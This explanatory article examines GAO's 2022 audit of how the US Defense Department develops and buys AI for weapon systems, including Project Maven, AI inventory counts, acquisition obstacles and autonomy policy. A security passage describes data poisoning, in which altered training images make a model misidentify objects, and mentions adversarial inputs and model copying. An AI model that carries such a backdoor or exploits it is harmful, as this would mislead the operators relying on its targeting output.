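# The 2022 GAO Report on Artificial Intelligence for US Weapon Systems (GAO-22-104765)

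## What the report is and how it was made

*Artificial Intelligence: Status of Developing and Acquiring Capabilities for Weapon Systems* (GAO-22-104765) is an audit report on how the US Department of Defense (DOD) develops and buys artificial intelligence (AI) for use in war. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, published it on February 17, 2022, as a letter to the chairman and ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee. By then, DOD had named AI a top modernization area and requested $874 million for fiscal year 2022 to directly support its AI efforts.

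Senate Report 116-236, which accompanied the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2021, included a provision for GAO to review how DOD was acquiring AI for warfighting. GAO examined, first, what is distinctive about AI and how far DOD had got with AI capabilities that support weapon systems and, second, what DOD was doing about the difficulties of developing, acquiring and deploying them. It defined these capabilities broadly, as any that DOD can use in warfighting operations to gain an advantage in decisions, speed, agility or strategy. A program that identifies vehicles in drone footage for an analyst therefore qualifies, even though it does not fire a weapon.

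GAO worked on the report from January 2021 to February 2022. Its staff interviewed, or got written answers from, more than 20 DOD organizations, including the offices for research, acquisition and operational testing, units in each military service, and the research laboratories. They also consulted four outside bodies, including the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in 2018. GAO based the report on these responses and on documents, including DOD's AI strategy, work statements for planned contracts, and DOD's first inventory of its AI projects. GAO did not run any AI systems or measure how well they performed.

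GAO interviewed four companies that work with DOD on AI: Ball Corporation, C3 AI, Zel Technologies and TRAX International. It picked three of them at random from three groups, which it had formed by type of project and responsible military service. This method, called stratified sampling, keeps a small sample from coming entirely from one kind of company. GAO still calls the sample non-generalizable, so the interviews can show that a company met some obstacle, but not what share of DOD's suppliers met it. GAO chose the fourth company itself and does not explain why.

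The report makes no recommendations, although GAO audits often do. GAO put its recommendations about DOD's AI planning in a companion report dated one day earlier. In this report, GAO matched every challenge it identified with at least one DOD effort meant to help, but it did not judge whether the efforts worked. DOD had either fielded them during 2021 or expected to have them ready within two years, so GAO considered it "too soon to assess their effectiveness". DOD reviewed a draft and sent only technical comments, which GAO incorporated where it saw fit. Because DOD had no recommendations to accept or reject, it had little reason to object, and its lack of objections is weak evidence that it agreed with GAO's account.

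### The kind of AI GAO meant

GAO sorts AI into three types, following its own 2018 technology assessment. In the oldest type, "expert knowledge", people write rules and the computer applies them. For example, users of aircraft maintenance software enter data in a set format, and the program diagnoses a malfunction using rules that maintenance professionals supplied. In the current type, machine learning, a developer supplies an algorithm and training data, and the computer learns from the data to predict an outcome. GAO's example is facial recognition. The third type, "contextual adaptation", would adapt to new situations without retraining and could explain its reasoning to users. GAO's hypothetical example is a ship that handles weather or contested waters it wasn't trained for, and plans and carries out missions much as a human would. GAO described this type as a possible future form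 of AI, and cited a 2021 Stanford University panel whose experts agreed that AI had not yet reached this stage.

Unless it notes otherwise, GAO uses "AI" to mean only machine learning. Machine learning was the main type of AI under development and the type that created new problems for DOD's buyers. Software that follows written rules raises few problems they had not already faced.

The report describes the technology of 2021. Officials from DOD's research and engineering office told GAO that the department was only starting to explore deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and had none in use. This seems inconsistent with Project Maven, a DOD program that finds objects in surveillance video. GAO lists Maven as already in operation, and deep neural networks had been standard for that task for years. GAO finished the report nine months before OpenAI released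 ChatGPT, and the report does not discuss generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images on request. In June 2026, by contrast, President Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that DOD's procedures for writing software with AI assistance have been in force since September 8.

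### Machine learning against traditional software

GAO's first question is essentially why DOD's decades of experience in buying software carry over so poorly to AI. The answer starts with where a program's behavior comes from. In traditional software, a person writes the instructions. GAO gives the example of a program that flags late invoices by turning their text red when the due date meets a condition. The report prints this condition backwards, so the text turns red if the due date is after today's date, when the invoice is not yet late. The error still illustrates how traditional software works, because the program would consistently flag every invoice that is not yet due, and anyone who read the code could find the faulty line and correct it.

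Nobody can write a line of code that defines what a submarine looks like, so developers train a model to recognize one in a video feed. They gather a large set of images of various submarines and tag each image with what it contains, producing labeled data. They then choose an algorithm, which here means a procedure for learning from examples, and run the images through it. Staff check where the model identified a submarine correctly and where it did not, and after an error they decide whether to modify the algorithm or train the model further. The resulting rule is stored in numbers that the training process has adjusted.

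Data are therefore one of the two main things needed to build AI, whereas developers can build traditional software without any. GAO refers to using thousands of images to train a model to recognize even a car. Training also takes a lot of computing power, usually from high-performance machines or a cloud service. The computing needs of traditional software range from those of a word processor to those of a command-and-control tool that simulates real conditions. GAO also mentions methods that learn without labels, which DOD's documents describe as less predictable and more challenging. This is now the most dated part of GAO's account, because large language models do most of their learning on unlabeled text, though a model that must find submarines in sensor data may still need labels.

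A trained model's output also differs, because it is a prediction and may be wrong. GAO discusses this together with the randomness in some algorithms, which can give different outputs for the same input. The two properties are separate. A submarine detector with fixed settings can return the same answer to the same image every time and still misjudge one image in twenty. The errors matter more than the randomness to whoever has to accept the detector into service. Testers cannot prove the detector correct. They can only count how often it errs on their test images, and that count is a guide to its behavior at sea only to the extent that images taken at sea resemble the test images.

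AI models often do not perform as well in conditions that differ from those they were trained on. GAO gives the example of a model that predicts when vehicles will need maintenance and was trained on vehicles in the desert. The model learns which readings came before breakdowns there. In a wet or cold place, where other parts fail and other signs come first, its predictions may get worse even though its code hasn't changed. GAO calls this model drift. A bug in traditional software is comparatively easy to trace because the same input reproduces it, while a drifting model keeps giving answers in the usual form. According to GAO, AI models need continuous monitoring while in use, whereas traditional software needs only periodic debugging.

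GAO also defines AI as systems that "continually get better at their assigned tasks", which is optimistic. A deployed model improves only if it learns from new data, and new data can also make it worse, as GAO acknowledges when it explains the purpose of monitoring.

These differences affect even Agile development, the modern approach in which a team releases the most basic useful version of its software and improves it with users' help. DOD officials generally favored Agile for AI. But officials from the Joint AI Center, then DOD's central AI office, and from the Defense Digital Service told GAO that DOD should not rush out a minimal version of anything meant for warfighting, since a model may behave unexpectedly once deployed. Under an Army publication that GAO cites, a model must meet an agreed performance threshold on the day of deployment and do the job better than people can. A translation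 model, for example, would have to outperform the analysts who normally translate the documents. Taken literally, that standard would exclude a model slightly less accurate than an analyst but a thousand times faster, which some commanders might well want.

### The offices and the rules

DOD created the Joint AI Center in 2018 to speed up the adoption of AI across the department. Its budget grew from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $278 million in fiscal year 2021. The center first ran small technical demonstrations, but in November 2020 it announced a shift toward helping other parts of DOD with expertise and shared tools. Most of the remedies GAO describes were the center's projects. In December 2021, when the audit was nearly done, the Deputy Secretary of Defense announced a successor to the center, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), which is the name of both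 an official and an office. The post took effect on February 1, 2022, and the new office had begun to take over the center's plans when GAO published the report 16 days later.

Two sets of rules applied to the systems under review. The first is DOD's list of five ethical principles for AI, from February 2020, which covers warfighting and office uses alike:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how DOD develops, deploys and uses AI.
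- Equitable: DOD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology well enough, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DOD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for its whole life.
- Governable: personnel can detect unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

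None of these principles sets a limit on acceptable bias or failure rates. The Joint AI Center told GAO that it had started to translate the principles into requirements a tester could check, with no date for finishing.

The second is Directive 3000.09, DOD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. GAO cited the November 2012 version, as amended in 2017, which DOD replaced on January 25, 2023. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article on a DOD website, Garamone (2023) described the core of the directive as unchanged and attributed the revision to advances in technology and changes in DOD's structure and in the security environment. In March 2026, the Congressional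 Research Service (2026), which does research for Congress, still listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as a DOD official pointed out to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2023). It requires review and realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or prompt the operator for more input.

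Most autonomous weapons also need approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons; operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles; and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It also addresses the problem of the desert-trained model by requiring the military services to monitor for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or environment come to differ substantially from what the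 officials approved, they must review it again.

Much of the AI in GAO's report is exempt from these requirements because the Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A program that recommends which weapon a commander should use against a threat is subject to the ethical principles and ordinary acquisition rules, but does not need this kind of senior review.

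On June 5, 2026, the White House gave DOD 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, in a memorandum that pressed for wider use of advanced AI models. *Defining Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The order followed a public dispute between DOD and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, DOD took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The deadline for the update was September 3, 2026, and it is unclear whether DOD has issued the new version.

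## What budget documents and program descriptions showed

Most of the figures on DOD's AI projects in GAO's report come from the department's April 2021 AI inventory. Congress had requested the inventory in December 2020, in a statement accompanying that year's appropriations act, because it was concerned about a lack of coordination among DOD's many AI programs. It gave the Joint AI Center 120 days to list every AI activity with its budget line, its current and planned funding, and any partners in universities or industry. The center started work in January 2021 and delivered a list of 685 projects in April, but the list did not include their funding.

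The center compiled the list from DOD's unclassified budget documents for the research and development account and the procurement account. DOD considers the exact method sensitive, so GAO left it out of the public version of its companion report, issued in March 2022. That version names the three categories the center used to sort projects, "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling", but omits their definitions. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the count or check how much AI a project needed to get on the list. DOD's own staff might have struggled to do so too, because GAO surveyed 39 DOD organizations and found no consistent definition of AI among them.

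Here is the breakdown that GAO published:

| DOD component | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force, including Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other DOD entities | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Total | 602 | 83 | 685 |

Research and development accounted for 602 of the 685 projects, or 88 percent. GAO considered this consistent with what officials had said, that most of DOD's AI, especially its AI for warfighting, was still in development. The Navy had a larger share of its projects in procurement (18 percent) than the Army (10 percent), which might mean that the Navy was further along, or just that it describes its purchases differently.

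### What the count can bear

The inventory left out classified projects and everything DOD pays for from its operations and maintenance account, including the center's own operating budget, because the center did not have those budget documents in a searchable digital form. The second omission matters more for the 88 percent figure. That account pays for running things, so it could be the only source of funding for an AI system that DOD finished years ago and now simply uses. The count therefore probably overstates the share of DOD's AI that was still in development.

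It is hard to know by how much, because the center could not estimate how many projects were missing. But at least 519 of the missing projects would have to be outside the research and development account for that account's share to fall to half. DOD is large enough for that to be possible, though it would mean the center had missed nearly as many projects as it found.

The type of budget account that funds an AI technology is also an imperfect sign of its maturity. DOD divides its research and development budget into seven categories, and only the first three generally cover science and technology, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering*, a February 2026 audit of DOD's technology office. Later categories include upgrades to systems already in service. The procurement account can also pay for an effective weapon with an AI component that works poorly.

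The 88 percent figure is for DOD's AI in general, which is a more basic problem with using it as evidence about weapons. The inventory covered AI for any purpose, and the budget documents did not describe projects well enough for the center to separate warfighting from, say, logistics. About a fifth of the list, 135 projects, came from DOD's information technology budget, whose rules exempt organizations from reporting investments embedded in weapon systems. The claim that most warfighting AI was still in development depends on officials' statements and the histories of individual programs.

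The unit being counted is also imprecise. GAO's weapons report refers to 685 "projects", while its companion report describes them as "project and line item accounts that include AI-related activities". One account can contain several AI projects, or a large program in which AI is only a small part.

To link the AI projects to actual weapons, GAO compared their titles with DOD's list of 88 major weapon systems for fiscal year 2021. It found 17 systems, or 19 percent, with a clearly identified AI project, including the MQ-9 drone and the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a military truck. This method misses any project whose title doesn't name the weapon it is for. That probably happened often, since most of the 685 projects were not yet tied to a specific system, and a program that recognizes vehicles in video could go on several kinds of drone. A match also doesn't show that the weapon itself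 contained AI, since a project tied to the truck might only predict when it needs repairs. The 17 systems are best read as the minimum number of major weapon systems with related AI projects.

The budget documents and program descriptions do not give a total for DOD's AI spending. AI is usually part of a larger program, and the budget documents do not list its cost separately. The closest figure is the $874 million request for fiscal year 2022, which a Joint AI Center official told GAO covered the center's operating budget and some other investments, but not all of DOD's spending on AI. Dividing that request by the 685 projects in the inventory would not give an average cost per project, because the request includes money that the inventory excluded and leaves out money for projects that the inventory listed.

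The two GAO reports classify the $874 million differently. The weapons report lists it alongside DOD's $14.7 billion request for science and technology, while the companion report includes it in that request. The companion report also cites the increase from $841 million the year before, or 4 percent, as a sign of AI's "rapidly growing importance".

### Project Maven

According to GAO, DOD's AI for warfighting mostly aimed to recognize targets in surveillance data, recommend actions to people on the battlefield (such as where to move troops), or make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. A few such capabilities were already in operation, but the only ones GAO named came from Project Maven.

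DOD set up Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with millions of hours of surveillance video. According to DOD's July 2017 article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the team began with 38 classes of objects that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. DOD analysts and engineers cleaned the data, and a contractor helped staff label it. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes what followed as the US military's first deployment of an advanced AI system to the battlefield.

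This history contradicts the statement by research and engineering officials that DOD had no deep learning in use. The Department of Defense article says that Maven uses neural networks and explicitly links the project to deep learning. In December 2017, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described Maven as a crash program to get deep learning into an active combat theater within six months of receiving money. A month before GAO published its report, Defense One (2022) still described the project as using deep learning on images. The officials could have been right only if Maven had dropped neural networks for older, worse methods, and there is no sign that it did.

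The statement, which GAO printed without comment, is therefore almost certainly false for DOD as a whole. The officials may have meant only their own office's work, since Maven belonged to the under secretary for intelligence. If so, the error is evidence of how little one part of DOD knew about another.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 provided $250 million for Maven, slightly less than the Joint AI Center's entire budget. The Pentagon's inspector general found in January 2022 that the project had monitored its contracts properly but had not documented its procedures, which could cause lapses as it grew and staff left, Defense One reported. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that DOD was dividing the project among several of its organizations in October 2022 and that an official complained Congress was holding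 up the move. One recipient was the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery. DefenseScoop has since reported on a joint memo announcing an evaluation of how well that agency had integrated Maven into its operations and fielded it.

Maven has grown since GAO's report, and the name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). DOD raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense ordered the department to make the system a program of record (a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget) by the end of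 the fiscal year in September.

DOD's AI chief has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Marine Corps officials told GAO in 2021 that they were working to build Maven's algorithms into their own systems. The Marine Corps has since given more of its staff access to Maven under a larger license that took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

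The same AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran, Harper reported. That is more than 340 targets a day. The figures show that DOD uses Maven on a large scale, but they are not evidence of accuracy. The officials did not say how often the software picked out the wrong object or how often a person caught the mistake, and both numbers are needed to judge accuracy.

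### Demonstrations and plans

Scarlet Dragon, the Army's target recognition project for airborne operations, came closest to Maven in maturity, and it depended on Maven for its data. An Army official told GAO that Maven also provided about 70 percent of its funding, with the rest coming from an Army radio program. Because a project can draw money from other programs, the number of budget accounts does not show the number of AI projects. The Army used Scarlet Dragon in live-fire drills every 90 days. In October 2021, in the largest recent drill, participants used it with Army, Air Force and Navy weapons to find and destroy targets. The organizers of a drill choose and place the targets, whereas an enemy would hide them.

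The Air Force held one demonstration of Artuu, its system for the U-2 spy plane, in December 2020. GAO writes that Artuu "was able to pilot" the aircraft but describes a narrower job, finding enemy launchers during a simulated strike. A small team at an Air Force laboratory built the system in 35 days, and Air Force officials considered the demonstration a success. They also said that Artuu would need significantly more training before it could operate in the real world, so the 35 days are a poor guide to how long a usable system would take.

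The Joint AI Center's Smart Sensor, a prototype, runs on a drone, where it processes video, identifies threats and immediately sends footage of them to analysts on the ground. In fiscal year 2021, the center committed about $50 million to it, nearly a fifth of the center's budget, and wanted it to work on other aircraft as well. GAO attributes this information to a center official and does not report any test results.

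For the remaining programs, GAO mostly describes what DOD intended them to do. The Air Force was developing the Advanced Battle Management System to give commanders a live picture of threats on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere, partly by using AI. The Space Force was working with the Air Force on a version for space. In 2020, GAO had already called for more clarity about the system's plans. The Army's Prometheus was meant to find targets in satellite images. The Navy's Undersea Warfare Decision Support System would give crews a shared picture of underwater activity and help them plan and carry out undersea missions.

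A Navy official also told GAO that the Navy was investing in AI to improve targeting for the Naval Strike Missile and the Mark 48 torpedo. GAO gives this work one sentence, with no budget, date or account of what the AI would do, although these are the only munitions among its examples. The other programs find things, display them or advise people, and a person or another system does the shooting. This is consistent with a Congressional Research Service statement, cited in a GAO footnote, that DOD had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory as of April 2021.

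These descriptions are better evidence than the 88 percent figure that most warfighting AI was in development, because they are about warfighting. However, GAO picked the examples and heard about most of them from the people responsible for them. Those officials are good sources on whether a project exists and roughly what it costs, but they also have an interest in its reputation. GAO does not give an error rate for any of the programs, including Maven.

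### Later counts of DOD's AI

DOD planned to extend the inventory to classified projects, operations and maintenance, and funding, and GAO recommended a proper plan for doing so. The figures that have appeared since then count different things. GAO staff worked with DOD officials to review a classified list of more than 200 "AI-related activities" for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April audit of how federal agencies buy AI, and picked four purchases from the list to study. For the civilian agencies in the audit, GAO could use the inventories of AI use cases that most federal agencies have to publish, but DOD is exempt from that requirement. CDAO officials told GAO that DOD had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026.

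The counts of 685, 378 and 200 measure different things, so they don't show that DOD's AI shrank. The 685 are budget accounts that contained some AI. The 200 are activities on a classified list, whereas the 2021 inventory left out classified projects. A use case is a specific scenario in which AI is employed, so one account could support a dozen use cases, several accounts could pay for one, and early research with no scenario yet might not count at all. The counts also don't reflect size. Maven has more than 100,000 users, but it can appear as a single line in a list of use cases, just like a trial in one office.

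All such counts also depend on the military services reporting their work, and DOD's central offices have trouble collecting this information. An official from the research and engineering office told GAO that its data cover only about 70 to 80 percent of the services' ongoing technology development projects. Officials from the same office said in 2021 that DOD had no deep learning in use, and the office has also been in charge of the CDAO since August 2025.

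The Washington Times (2026) applied the 70 to 80 percent estimate specifically to AI, hypersonics, advanced computing and space technology, each of which it says received more than a billion dollars in 2025. GAO's wording covers technology projects of every kind, so the share for AI could be higher or lower. The estimate is also one person's guess. The office could not calculate what share of the projects it was missing because it does not know how many there were.

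The two sides disagree about who is at fault. Officials in the research office told GAO that the services respond slowly, worry about how the office will use their data, and do not seem to have a complete view of their own projects. Air Force officials replied that the office already receives more data than it has the staff to analyze. Both accounts are probably partly true, and both suggest that a reliable count will be hard to get.

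The office has started a pilot program to extract investment data directly from the services' research and development budgets instead of having to request it. The Joint AI Center took a similar approach in 2021. The pilot has run into a similar difficulty, because the office has not yet worked out how to classify projects that involve more than one technology.

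## What officials and companies said stood in the way

To explain why so little AI had reached troops, GAO relied mainly on what DOD officials, outside experts and companies told it, and drew seven obstacles from their answers. Four had long troubled DOD's ordinary software: slow acquisition, no shared digital infrastructure, too few skilled staff, and cyberattack. The other three came with AI: unusable data, weapons with no room for computers, and users who do not trust the output. GAO also described how promising technology stalls between the laboratory and the weapon program.

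### Old software problems that AI makes worse

DOD designed its traditional acquisition process for hardware. A program fixes its requirements early, then works through design, testing and production in order. This suits a ship's hull, which is expensive to change once built, but it suits AI badly. Developers find out what a model can do only by training and trying it, and a better model may appear before DOD has signed the contract for the previous one. GAO reported that the National Security Commission on AI and officials from an industry group both raised this mismatch. The industry officials added that the process can keep out small companies, which know less about DOD's rules than its usual contractors do.

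GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, puts the average time from the start of a major program to its first usable capability at just over 12 years. The 43 programs that had reached that point took 132 months on average, and 17 that had not expected to take 149. Together they average about 11.4 years, so the headline figure fits the unfinished programs better. GAO expects the average to rise because several programs have delayed earlier milestones without changing their delivery dates. At 12 years, a program that started in April 2017, the same month as Project Maven, would deliver in 2029. These times are for whole weapons, and GAO left out programs on DOD's separate pathway for software. The figures suggest how long it might take before a new weapon could carry an AI component, but they don't measure how much time AI itself adds.

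Officials still had the same complaint in GAO's April 2026 audit of AI purchases. Staff of the Army's Project Linchpin, which sets up shared infrastructure for AI, said that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not reflect how AI works. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that by then what agencies are buying is no longer innovative.

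The 2026 audit also describes problems that buying AI quickly can cause, which the 2022 report largely leaves out. DOD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get the technology quickly, and officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet a deadline, but the contract's terms did not let the agency require testing after the award. Some of the time in a slow process is spent defining what the government wants, and a faster process still has to include that work.

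For the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Bowne invited 370 US firms to take a survey, received 111 complete responses, and interviewed 15 respondents. The firms found DOD an attractive customer despite its contract law and procurement practices, which Bowne ranks among the most significant obstacles. Bowne favors wider use of "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most federal procurement rules and let both sides negotiate terms such as who owns the software.

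This supports what the industry group told GAO, but the interviews come from the same period as GAO's, since Bowne had already written about them in a contracting magazine by February 2021. The sample was also not random. About 77 percent of the firms had already performed a DOD contract, and firms that did not want to work with DOD had less reason to respond.

The lack of shared infrastructure mostly causes duplicated work. Officials at DOD headquarters and in the military services told GAO that the department's components developed AI in isolation, which kept them from sharing data and tools. Two services could each pay to label pictures of the same tank. According to Joint AI Center documents, a team without access to tools and computing power may never try AI. The center was building a shared platform at the time, so it had an interest in stressing the need for one, but the Commission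 and officials elsewhere in DOD agreed that one was needed.

The Commission called the shortage of digital talent the government's greatest obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI. DOD's education strategy acknowledged that companies have a clear advantage in recruiting and keeping such people. A Navy official told GAO that the military did not have an occupational category for AI. The shortage makes it harder for DOD to buy AI as well as build it, since a contracting team with no data scientist may be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one. In GAO's 2026 audit, Department of Veterans Affairs officials said they had this problem and struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise.

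AI systems have the same security flaws as other software, plus some of their own. The Commission found documented cases of attackers fooling finished models with misleading input, copying models, and poisoning training data. An official from the Defense Digital Service told GAO that in data poisoning, an adversary alters part of an image in the training data so that the model learns to misidentify what it shows. The image may look unchanged to a person. Programmers cannot find the fault by reading the code because it lies in what the model has learned, and the model may still do well on ordinary test images.

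DOD might also have trouble working out the cause of a failure. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the guidance for DOD's software acquisition pathway, a process that the department introduced in 2020 to deliver software in quick, repeated releases. They found that the guidance does not clearly require a program to record which data, model and software went into each release. Without that record, the program office might not be able to tell whether poisoned data or an ordinary software exploit caused a targeting failure.

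### Data that nobody can use

DOD collects enormous amounts of data, but officials from its research and engineering office told GAO that when program staff say they have data available, the data are typically unusable for AI. They are usually raw, unlabeled images or recordings, which can't be used to train a model. Labeling military equipment may require a trained analyst, and these analysts already have little time to spare.

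Officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for DOD, thought labeling all the data already collected would be too hard. They wanted DOD to give programs incentives to store data in a standard format that AI systems can use. An acquisition official suggested building new platforms with sensors that gather training data. Both ideas would help future models but do little for the data DOD already has.

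By 2026, officials were more worried about who owns the data. Maven staff told GAO that they still needed more training on data rights after a two-day meeting on the subject with lawyers and contracting staff. FEMA could not share its model's output with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract.

Lugo and Davis trace part of the data problem to DOD's guidance. They compared two hypothetical programs, one that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets and a conventional one for flight planning, and checked whether the guidance told each program's staff what to do during planning. It was generally adequate for the flight-planning program. For the targeting program, it directly covered testing but only partly covered data, security and traceability, upkeep after fielding, and human oversight. It did not clearly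 require staff to document where training data came from, how good the labels had to be, or which version of the data they had used. Without these records, a program could field a working model and later be unable to retrain it.

Lugo and Davis's diagnosis differs somewhat from GAO's in 2022. They consider the software pathway a workable basis for buying AI, but say a program office has to know about supplementary documents and piece them together. Even the good result on testing depends on separate guidance from the CDAO. However, only one of the two researchers rated the guidance. They also did not follow any real programs, so their study can show where the instructions are thin but not whether this caused problems.

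### Finding room on the aircraft

Unlike AI in an office, AI in a weapon often cannot use a distant data center, because DOD expects to fight in places where an enemy has cut its access to the cloud. The model then has to run on board, on computers that take up space, add weight and draw electrical power. Older platforms may have little spare space, weight capacity or power.

GAO gives the example of the U-2 spy plane, which first flew in 1955. Staff at the Air Force's U-2 laboratory wanted to install an AI capability on the aircraft, but the program office initially told them the plane had no processing space available. The laboratory staff then inspected the plane themselves and found one obsolete computing area they could use.

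The office responsible for the aircraft did not know, or had not checked, what it could hold. If other program offices are similar, some platforms may have more room than their managers think. Still, a single obsolete computing area is little space, and a second AI system would have needed another one. Officials from every military service told GAO that it would be difficult to understand and create the necessary capacity on existing platforms. GAO does not say how much space, weight or power a typical system needs, so it is hard to tell how many platforms have a serious problem.

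### Why users hesitate

An operator who sees a model mark a truck as a missile launcher may want to know why, and when the model tends to be wrong, but this is hard to explain because the rule the model applied is spread across a mass of numbers. DOD officials told GAO that the more advanced a model is, the harder its output is to explain, and the department's operational testers had the same difficulty. According to DOD's documents, users may distrust a system if they can't get a simple account of what it does and how to use its output. An analyst who rechecks every frame of video saves no time, and Navy officials said that AI has limited benefit if operators still have to do the whole job by hand.

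GAO treats this hesitancy as an obstacle to adoption, which is right only if the model deserves more trust than operators give it. Operators are sensible to hesitate when nobody has shown how often a model errs. A good track record can also earn trust without explanations, as it does for many instruments that people rely on but could not explain. Such a record is hard to establish for AI. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO for the 2026 audit that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex.

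GAO also discusses Google's withdrawal from Project Maven under the heading of trust. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's part in the project for ethical reasons, and Google pulled out completely, according to a RAND report that GAO cites. The employees objected to working on Maven at all, so a more accurate or explainable model would probably not have changed their minds.

DOD found other vendors, and Maven has since grown far beyond its original size. Google later worked with DOD on AI for disaster responders and for diagnosing cancer in service members. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government, reported an agreement with Google for government-wide use of the company's AI, as GAO noted in 2026. DOD therefore lost a supplier on one project because of the protest, but there is no sign that it lost the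 capability. GAO does not say whether changing vendors caused a delay. DOD's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over safeguards showed that the risk remains.

### From the laboratory to the field

DOD calls the gap between its laboratories and its weapon programs the "valley of death". Laboratories develop a technology until they have demonstrated it, but acquisition programs, which have schedules and budgets to meet, often want it to be more mature before they take it on. If neither side pays for the work in between, DOD shelves a technology that worked in the demonstration. Officials from the military laboratories told GAO that they expected AI to face the same difficulty as other emerging technologies. This was mainly a prediction, since most of the AI was not mature enough to have reached this gap.

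Some laboratories were trying to prevent the problem. DARPA officials said they try to meet the eventual users before starting a project. The Navy's surface warfare center at Dahlgren first assesses whether an acquisition program could take over the AI, including whether the program would have the necessary data and computing power.

Programs do not always insist on mature technology. GAO's July 2026 assessment found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered DOD's pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Programs on this pathway are supposed to finish within five years, and many struggled to mature their technology in that time. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. DOD agreed with GAO's recommendation that such programs should start only with mature technologies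 or develop the immature ones separately. That should make schedules more realistic, but the separate development would still need funding, and the lack of such funding created the valley of death.

AI can also take longer than ordinary software to reach a first usable version. A programmer can release one useful function and add others later, but an AI team has to gather and label data, train a model and test it in realistic conditions before even one function works reliably. The Army standard of outperforming people on the day of deployment makes a first version even harder to achieve. GAO acknowledges that a simpler AI capability can be useful while developers work on a fuller one. It says only that the first version "may take longer", and does not compare the times of actual projects.

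### How strong the evidence is

Several earlier studies reached similar conclusions. In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts advising DOD, said that slow acquisition, missing shared infrastructure and poor career paths for digital talent impeded modern software. The same year, RAND judged that DOD was unlikely to scale up its operational AI in the near term and found that DOD had no metrics for progress toward its AI goals. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that the United States was not prepared to defend itself in the AI era.

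These sources are only partly independent. GAO read the Commission's and RAND's reports and then interviewed their authors, so it could have received the same finding twice. Outside researchers also depend heavily on what DOD officials tell them. Even Bowne was working at the Air Force's AI Accelerator, one of the offices GAO consulted. I would expect some agreement among these sources even if they were all missing something.

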